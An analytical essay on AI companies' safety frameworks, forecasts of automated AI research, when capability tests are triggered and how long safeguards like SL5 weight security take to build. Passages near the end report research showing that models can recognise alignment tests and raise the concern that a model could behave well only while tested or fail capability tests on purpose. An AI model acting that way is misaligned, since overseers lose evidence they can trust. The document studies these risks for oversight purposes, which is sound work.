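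Anthropic retired the alignment goal after meeting only part of it. It had kept Claude's Constitution, the public document on how Claude should behave, up to date, and it had used interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, in its audits. But it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned, and it had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to drop the checks, but the roadmap now has no dated alignment goal. The only remaining alignment promise is to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them.

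In October, Anthropic also widened the broad security goal to include the physical security of data centers and the security of the platforms it runs on its own hardware, but kept the deadline of July 1, 2027. That was the furthest date in the May version, when it was almost 14 months away, and Anthropic has not set a later one. By early December 2026, it was less than seven months away, and the other four open goals were due within six weeks. Anthropic took 20 months to go from describing ASL-3 to activating it, so a project of that length would not fit in the time the roadmap now covers.

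### A security deadline that comes after the danger

In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", yet the deadline for broad security hardening was July 1, 2027, three to six months later. Theft of such a model would be especially serious, and Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security of about SL4 once models are this capable.

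Anthropic seems to have noticed the gap, or at least did not promise to close it. It wrote that by the time its models reached that level, it expected to have accomplished "most of" its goals, including the security research projects, safeguard testing, attack investigations, policy proposals, central records and alignment audits, but it did not list the broad hardening.

The October version has the same forecast, list and deadline. The list still includes the policy goal Anthropic had already completed and the alignment work it had just retired as a goal, so the company probably did not reconsider this part when it updated the rest.

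By its own account, Anthropic then met the threshold early. In the autumn of 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to the US securities regulator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares three versions of the filing. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 9, it published an assessment that put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, with some uncertainty. On November 10, it wrote in the filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, though it did not think its current models had met it.

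METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), read METR's findings as showing that they had. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential data.

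Readers can't settle this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

If Anthropic finishes the broad hardening on time, it will do so almost eight months after it declared the threshold met. This is less alarming than it sounds because the ASL-3 protections are already in place, many of the new improvements will arrive before the final deadline, and the declaration concerned models that Anthropic expects to build. But the roadmap had given early 2027 as a plausible date, so Anthropic had no slack even on its own forecast. A company for which being late is much worse than being early should plan for an early plausible date.

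Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No roadmap goal had called for this pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he still described stopping AI development itself as infeasible and undesirable.

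### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

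OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is about as distant as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, though its speedup criterion is more demanding. The Critical level is met by a superhuman AI research scientist, or by AI that, for several months, produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace.

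OpenAI did not specify the safeguards for the Critical level, but wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified them. This can be a sound arrangement for a distant level, but only if the company does stop, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. An automated researcher need not be superhuman, so OpenAI could reach this goal without reaching the Critical level. But the two are close enough that a company planning for the first should be preparing safeguards for the second. The 2025 framework contains no deadline for those safeguards.

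The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. It is more specific about security than OpenAI's framework. It recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI.

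Google DeepMind's framework lets its security staff plan years in advance, because they can find out today what SL4 requires and how long it would take. The framework is less definite on other points. Google DeepMind called the security levels recommendations, and noted that one company's security does far less good if the rest of the field does not match it. It also defined a capability level at which a model could evade human control even while people monitored its reasoning, but left the safeguards for that level to further research. It gave no dates for any of this.

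### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The February 2025 frameworks from the other large US developers, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, are shorter. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. Amazon's includes a threshold for fully automated AI research, and Amazon promised not to release models past its thresholds without suitable safeguards. Microsoft rates models from low to critical on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and promised to reduce any high or critical risk before release.

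xAI's framework of August 2025 has the shortest horizon. Its main criteria are test scores for the model that xAI is about to release. For example, the model should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular honesty test. These numbers are easy to check. They do not describe a more dangerous future model or what xAI would do about one.

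| Framework | Furthest capability level | Safeguards for that level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI that replaces its researchers or doubles the pace of progress | Dated company goals; about SL4 only as advice to the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | To be specified; development halts until then |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI that automates AI research, or evades control despite monitoring | SL4 recommended for the former; research for the latter |
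| Amazon, February 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | No release without safeguards |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Critical risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Reduce the risk before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | Stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Test limits for the next model | Filters and training to stay within the limits |

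Four of the seven frameworks cover automated AI research, but none covers models much more capable than their developers. Only Anthropic's includes dated goals for future safeguards. The companies therefore differ more in how much preparation they have planned than in how capable a model they have considered.

### What the law requires companies to look at

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code contains the only forecasting requirement in any of these laws. A company that signs it must describe the safeguards for each tier of risk the company defines, and estimate when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier its models have reached.

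The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

This is close to what a company needs in order to decide when to start building safeguards, but the code does not call for an estimate of how long they will take. A company could report that it expects to reach the next tier in nine months, and list safeguards that take eighteen, without having to point out the difference. Outsiders may not notice it, because the company gives the full framework to the EU's AI Office and needs to publish at most a summary.

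SB 53, the California law that made frameworks compulsory for large developers, requires each framework to include thresholds for catastrophic risk, which may be "multiple-tiered". The developer must review the framework "at least once per year" and update it where appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires a yearly review.

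Neither state asks a developer when it expects to reach the next threshold. A company whose framework covers only its current models could comply with the law for years, as long as it reviewed the framework every year. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, it may give them a reason to keep ambitious long-range goals out of the legally binding document. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents for requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

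### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did the most detailed grading, scoring the twelve frameworks that existed in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered finding, analyzing, and treating risks, as well as governance. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

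Two of the most common gaps directly affect planning ahead. Companies generally did not give a number for how much risk they would accept, and did not say at what capability level they would pause development. Without a number for acceptable risk, a company can't calculate how early to be ready, because the calculation needs an acceptable chance of being late. The researchers graded the frameworks before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which made its pause commitments more conditional but added the dated roadmap, so Anthropic's score might now be higher or lower.

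The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies more broadly, on what they do as well as what they write. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies from A to F, using 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. The area most relevant to how far ahead companies look is existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored higher than a D in that area.

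## How much warning forecasts and tests give

Among the large US developers, only Anthropic has published dated goals for future safeguards. The others will probably start the lengthy work on theirs when a forecast or test suggests that a threshold is near. A forecast can come years ahead, but forecasters often change their minds. A test result is harder to dispute, but it describes a model that already exists.

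### The METR time horizon

Many forecasts start from the METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures this by giving the model software tasks and estimating how long a skilled person would need for each. A model with a five-hour time horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, but it fails half the tasks of that length.

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, or growing roughly threefold a year. It then revised the benchmark for 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the revised figures, reports recent growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

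The company in the earlier example uses the time horizon as a trigger, with a threshold at 160 hours and a need for 23 months' warning. It would have to act at about 16 hours if the old pace held, but at about two hours if the time horizon grew tenfold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours by January 2026, so the company would have missed the two-hour trigger before it learned that the pace had changed.

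In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress looked faster. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Even if the old seven-month doubling returned, 12 hours in March would grow to about 32 by the end of December.

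She did not take the 12 hours literally, and a company setting a trigger shouldn't either. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models could already do almost all the tasks in the benchmark, and for the longest tasks METR often had to guess how long a person would take. At tenfold growth a year, models need 13 months to get from 5.3 hours to 66. At the old pace they need about two years. The uncertainty in one measurement therefore represents about as much time as the lead time of a major safeguard.

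*METR Time Horizons* also gives a reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company can multiply this spending quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### Forecasts that moved by a year in three months

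The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In February 2026, the group judged that progress was slower than in the scenario. In April, it moved its forecast dates earlier for an AI that could take over all of a company's coding. Coding is only part of research, so those dates are not directly comparable with the group's later ones, which concern two more advanced milestones.

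The first milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds of SAR arriving before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, assuming nobody slows development much. They put the chance of reaching the second milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

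A company whose safeguard takes two months to decide on and 18 months to build needs 20 months of warning. If in August it had planned for Kokotajlo's median date, it would have had 28 months left and could have waited eight of them. By November 10, less than three months later, the forecast had moved a year or more earlier, into 2027. Any date in 2027 was then less than 14 months away, so the company would have been at least six months late.

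Planning for an early date, as the newsvendor rule recommends, would have helped, though perhaps not enough. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues now think AI is speeding up progress by that much. They base the 1.7 on METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and its finding that AI probably caused about 80 percent of the increase (80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). On this measure, progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

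The group then used several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Its existing model, keeping only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", or judgment about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the link between benchmark gains and research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
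| Extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These dates are up to 16 months apart, and the five methods are not fully independent, since most draw on data from Anthropic. The group said METR's report was the biggest single influence on its forecast, and described its own explanation for the August model's failure as highly preliminary.

Someone who expects slower progress can therefore question METR's figure. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI also caused 80 percent of that increase, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On that reading, little about November was unexpected.

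Released models also show less sign of faster progress than internal ones do. Mowshowitz, who finds the case for faster progress convincing, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. A single unusually large training run can cause such a jump, after which later models return to trend. The recent internal models make that explanation hard to sustain, but outsiders cannot test them.

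People disagree more deeply about whether the speedup will lead to further acceleration. Improvements to training methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI helps them find the easy improvements sooner, they will be left with the hard ones sooner, and AI will have to keep getting more helpful just to maintain the new pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so skeptics cannot check it.

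### How frameworks decide when to test

Testing a model thoroughly takes time, so companies need a rule for when to do it. The early frameworks used increases in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's rule from the same year was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. At the tenfold yearly growth that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated in 2023, a model line takes the following times to cover these distances:

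| Framework | Test at each | At tenfold growth a year | At double that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold increase | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold increase | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold increase | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

Anthropic also set a three-month limit for any model, and Google DeepMind set one for further training of a finished model. Anthropic extended its limit to six months in October 2024.

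Unlike a rule based on the calendar, a rule based on effective compute adjusts to faster progress, because the tests come sooner when models improve sooner. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their effective-compute multiples when they rewrote their frameworks in 2025, and the firmest timing rule in Anthropic's current policy is a Risk Report every three to six months. If progress has doubled in speed, six months between reports allows as much progress as a year did at the old pace.

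Frameworks also include tests for abilities that come before the dangerous one, to gain time. The easy biology questions described earlier serve this purpose. For automated research, the checkpoint in Anthropic's 2024 policy was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 seems to have passed the upper end of that range, but a model's METR time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and Anthropic's checkpoint may require a higher success rate.

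An early-warning test is useful mainly until models pass it. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by the summer of 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. Nearly every new model now passes, and the tests can't distinguish a model slightly past the warning level from one about to replace the research staff. Anthropic has had to look for other evidence, such as employee surveys, the amount of code employees produce, and trends across many benchmarks.

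### The AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented example of a company trying to interpret such evidence. To judge whether progress has doubled, Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained pace before AI was helping much. To meet the threshold, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

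In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a field. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey had a small sample and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also covered only full automation, leaving out the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing anyone. METR asked for more leading indicators, signs that appear before the capability does.

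One such indicator already available was the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. On July 8, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on researchers' output. Coding is only part of the job, so the estimated gain was much smaller than eightfold, but a researcher's effective output more than doubled in every model he tried. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him, and no one else had checked the mathematics.

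Cotra explains that doubling researchers' output falls well short of the threshold. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling its pace requires discovering better methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Discovery depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speedup in discovery. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of that speedup, Cotra estimates that output must rise four- to ninefold, or about tenfold once she includes the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Staff at Anthropic informally reported about twelvefold.

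Under the same assumptions, if researchers' output only doubles, the discovery of better methods speeds up by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by 20 to 30 percent. The code figures in July were therefore strong evidence that something had changed, but weak evidence that the threshold was close. Even a timely leading indicator can leave a company unsure whether it has two months or two years.

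Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August, covering models up to July 15. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, when Anthropic was unsure whether it had already crossed it.

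By then METR had begun a longer study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. For eleven weeks from mid-August, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

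The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
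| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
| Threshold in Anthropic's policy | 2 | 24 |

The threshold is well inside the confidence interval, so this measurement cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 misleading. Most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but a lot of research work is not well specified.

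METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it was less sure how much AI contributed. Its figure of about 80 percent applies to the current acceleration, and it thought other causes had probably helped in late 2025. This matters for the baseline because a company's progress could speed up for ordinary reasons before AI becomes the main cause. The data may then show one smooth acceleration, although only the part caused by AI counts toward the threshold.

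Because of Anthropic's redactions, the published numbers are the weaker part of the case. But much of the evidence that METR could not publish could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. METR could say whether its conclusions depended on the unpublished evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR's account is better than an ordinary company statement because someone outside Anthropic has seen the data, but readers have to trust METR's judgment without being able to follow its reasoning.

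The documents allow a rough estimate of how much warning the public got. In mid-August, Anthropic held that it had not reached a factor of two. Less than three months later, on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, eight days after warning investors. If the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, which METR finds plausible, the public learned of the crossing almost four months after it happened. Anthropic's roadmap gave more notice, because in May, about six months before the November determination, it named early 2027 as a plausible date for this level of capability. None of these periods would have been long enough for a safeguard that takes 18 months.

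### Why tests come late

After testing a model, developers need several more before they can tell a faster trend from one good result. METR dated the change of pace to October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026. Anthropic, despite having better access, warned investors in an October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened.

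Companies can also be slow to notice failures in their existing safeguards. The August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not spotted the gap earlier and had to revise its past risk assessment for the worse.

A test result can also be too low. It measures what the testers got out of the model at the time, and other people may later get more out of the same weights with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Developers call this problem under-elicitation. Anthropic's six-month rule from 2024 responded to it by requiring a new assessment once half a year of such improvements had accumulated. The problem is worse for outsiders, who use the models with far less computing power than the companies do, so a public test can understate what the same model does inside the company.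 Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference in computing power at something like 10,000-fold, though that is a loose figure.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In a study from November 2026 listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test could behave well only while the test lasts. For capability thresholds, the worry is that a model could fail tests on purpose. The study is not evidence that any model does this, but a developer that cannot rule it out should put less weight on the low scores that allow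 it to continue without new safeguards.

### Acting on expected capabilities

One remedy is for a company to act on what it expects its next models to do. Anthropic's policy allows this, and the company relied partly on such expectations for its November determination. Zinner points out that Anthropic's investor filing describes much of the available evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". A company that waited for those indicators would be making a safety decision about models it had already built.

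Forecasts give earlier warning than tests because a company usually knows something about its next model long before it can test it, including how much computing power it will use and how well the smaller trial versions did. If Anthropic had waited for a current model to meet the threshold, it would still have been waiting when it released Claude Mythos 5.2.

The company loses a result that others can check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of a future model's results during its study but could not discuss them because of Anthropic's redactions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it reached the determination early, late or at the right time.

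An expectation is also easier to bend than a test score, because a company that wants to avoid a costly safeguard can always find reasons to expect a little less. Anthropic's incentives in November were mixed. A company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about risks early, but AI that doubles the speed of its research is also a selling point. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the determination, describes an offer of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion. The determination may well have been sincere, but readers cannot infer that from the filing.

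A company that acts on expectations will sometimes prepare too early for a model. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by a year in three months on new evidence, and they could move back if the 1.4 figure turns out to be more accurate. For a safeguard that takes 18 months, preparing too early is usually a less serious mistake than preparing too late.

A company could make its expectations easier to check by recording the scores and research speedup it predicts before it trains a model, then giving that record to an outside evaluator to compare with the results. METR's access was a partial step toward this. If Anthropic lets METR return once the predicted model exists, METR could find out how accurate the forecast behind such a determination was, which would help people judge the next one.

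## How long safety measures take to prepare

In the best-documented case so far, the public learned from Anthropic's roadmap about six months ahead that AI might soon speed up research dramatically, while test results provided no advance warning. Very few safeguards can be prepared in six months. The lead times below come from the best-documented case of each kind of safeguard, and some are much more reliable than others.

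| Measure | Case | Time | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against the most capable states (SL5) | Plans from 2025 and 2026 | Two to four years, if work starts at once | Weak: nobody has finished such a project |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic's ASL-3 | About 20 months from definition to use | Moderate: the dates are public, but the starting point is unclear |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A laboratory trial with 153 novices | Eight months from first participants to publication | Firm for the trial, but preparation came on top |
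| Interpretability research | Anthropic's own target | 2027 as a goal, 2030 to 2035 as a bet | Very weak |

### Five levels of security

Many frontier AI companies use a scale from RAND (2024) to measure how well they protect their model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined each level by the attackers it should stop. They then listed the minimum measures a company would need for each level.

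| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defense |
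| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware that limits outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified hardware, eight layers |

A company can reach the first two levels largely by buying good products and using them consistently. Higher levels require changes to its hardware, its buildings and the way its researchers work. Limits on outgoing data are one example. RAND suggested limiting a server that holds the weights to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need almost 300 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND warned that a compressed or partial copy might be good enough, but even a copy a tenth of the size would take almost 30 years. At SL3, a company can enforce such a limit in software. At SL4, RAND no longer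 trusts software at the critical points, so the company needs special hardware and perhaps a different data center layout.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The most specific early estimate of the wait comes secondhand from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish 2024), which said RAND's work suggested that some of the research could take up to five years. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, said he did not know enough to judge the figure and hoped it was wrong.

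Because costs rise steeply from level to level, RAND generally advised companies to finish one level before investing in the next. It made an exception for companies that need to climb several levels within a few years, advising them to identify the slowest measures from the higher levels and start those while still working on the lower ones. Project managers call such measures long-lead items, because they take so long to obtain that they must be ordered before the rest of the plan is settled.

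### What a company must decide before it builds

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) listed long-lead items for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center companies. They considered an attack by a state operation with the strength of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work.

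Much of the list concerns buildings. Rooms that hold the weights need an unbroken enclosure, usually without windows, and shielding that keeps spies from picking up the equipment's radio emissions, which builders should install from the start. Each copy of the weights has to stay inside one facility, and staff may move large amounts of data between sites only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers. A company would therefore need to know how it will train its models before it chooses its sites.

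SL5 also requires changes to AI chips, which should protect the weights even if attackers have taken over the surrounding computer or can physically reach the hardware. In March 2026, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs were not intended to stop physical attacks. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so an AI company has to submit its requirements before the maker settles the design or wait for a later generation.

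Vetting staff also takes time. The draft sorts employees into five tiers by how closely the company has vetted them. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that US government clearances are too slow for the AI industry, where many technical staff are not US citizens. She and her colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough. If it can't, companies may need new legal powers, which would take time to legislate.

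No one can say how long it will take to prepare one item on the list, protection against malicious data. Models learn from outside data, where an attacker can hide instructions or sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to hold this data in a separate area and screen it, but they acknowledge that current screening does not stop sophisticated attackers and that a real solution needs research breakthroughs.

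### When SL5 could be ready

The task force wants AI labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which Thiergart and colleagues say requires starting now. That is between two and almost four years after their March 2026 draft. They also want a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The slow work would go ahead unconditionally, and only the disruptive restrictions on daily work would wait for a test or forecast.

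That schedule is still late for its main purpose, protecting a lab that is close to automating AI research. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic already considers its own threshold for automated research met. The task force's host organization thinks SL5 will probably come after automated AI research unless something changes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

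Sella Nevo made a similar estimate in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wrote that even if US national security depended on protecting AI from hostile states tomorrow, the country would be "years away" from being able to do it. He proposed a government program of two to three years, starting with a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run models without training them, and finally full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. Each stage depends on the one before, so extra money would shorten the program only up to a point. The pilot facilities would also serve as emergency storage for a model found to be dangerous after training.

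These estimates agree partly because they come from the same people. Nevo was the first author of the RAND report, from which the task force took its levels, and security executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud appear in the acknowledgments of both documents. RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, which would make the lead time much shorter than the plans suggest. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state, in which case no amount of preparation would be enough.

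Progress so far gives little reason to expect a faster schedule. In February 2024, Ladish, an outsider, informally guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart, also an outsider making an informal guess, put most labs at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with perhaps a few SL4 measures at the most advanced labs. People were still writing the standards in July 2026, when a workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on RAND's standard for SL3 and on the draft for SL5. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, but only for running trained models.

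Anthropic is the only lab that has publicly estimated how long part of this would take. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, or by May 2027 to May 2028. That fits the task force's dates. By October, Anthropic had listed the controls it would need and started putting some into production, but it had largely left out physical security, the part that builders should include from the start.

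Even the security team takes years to assemble. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger, so a company of 5,000 employees would need 250. Ladish recalled that Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024.

### How Anthropic built ASL-3

The 20 months between Anthropic defining ASL-3 and activating it are the best available measure of how long misuse safeguards take to prepare. Besides security controls, ASL-3 required a way to stop people from getting weapons advice from a model that could give it.

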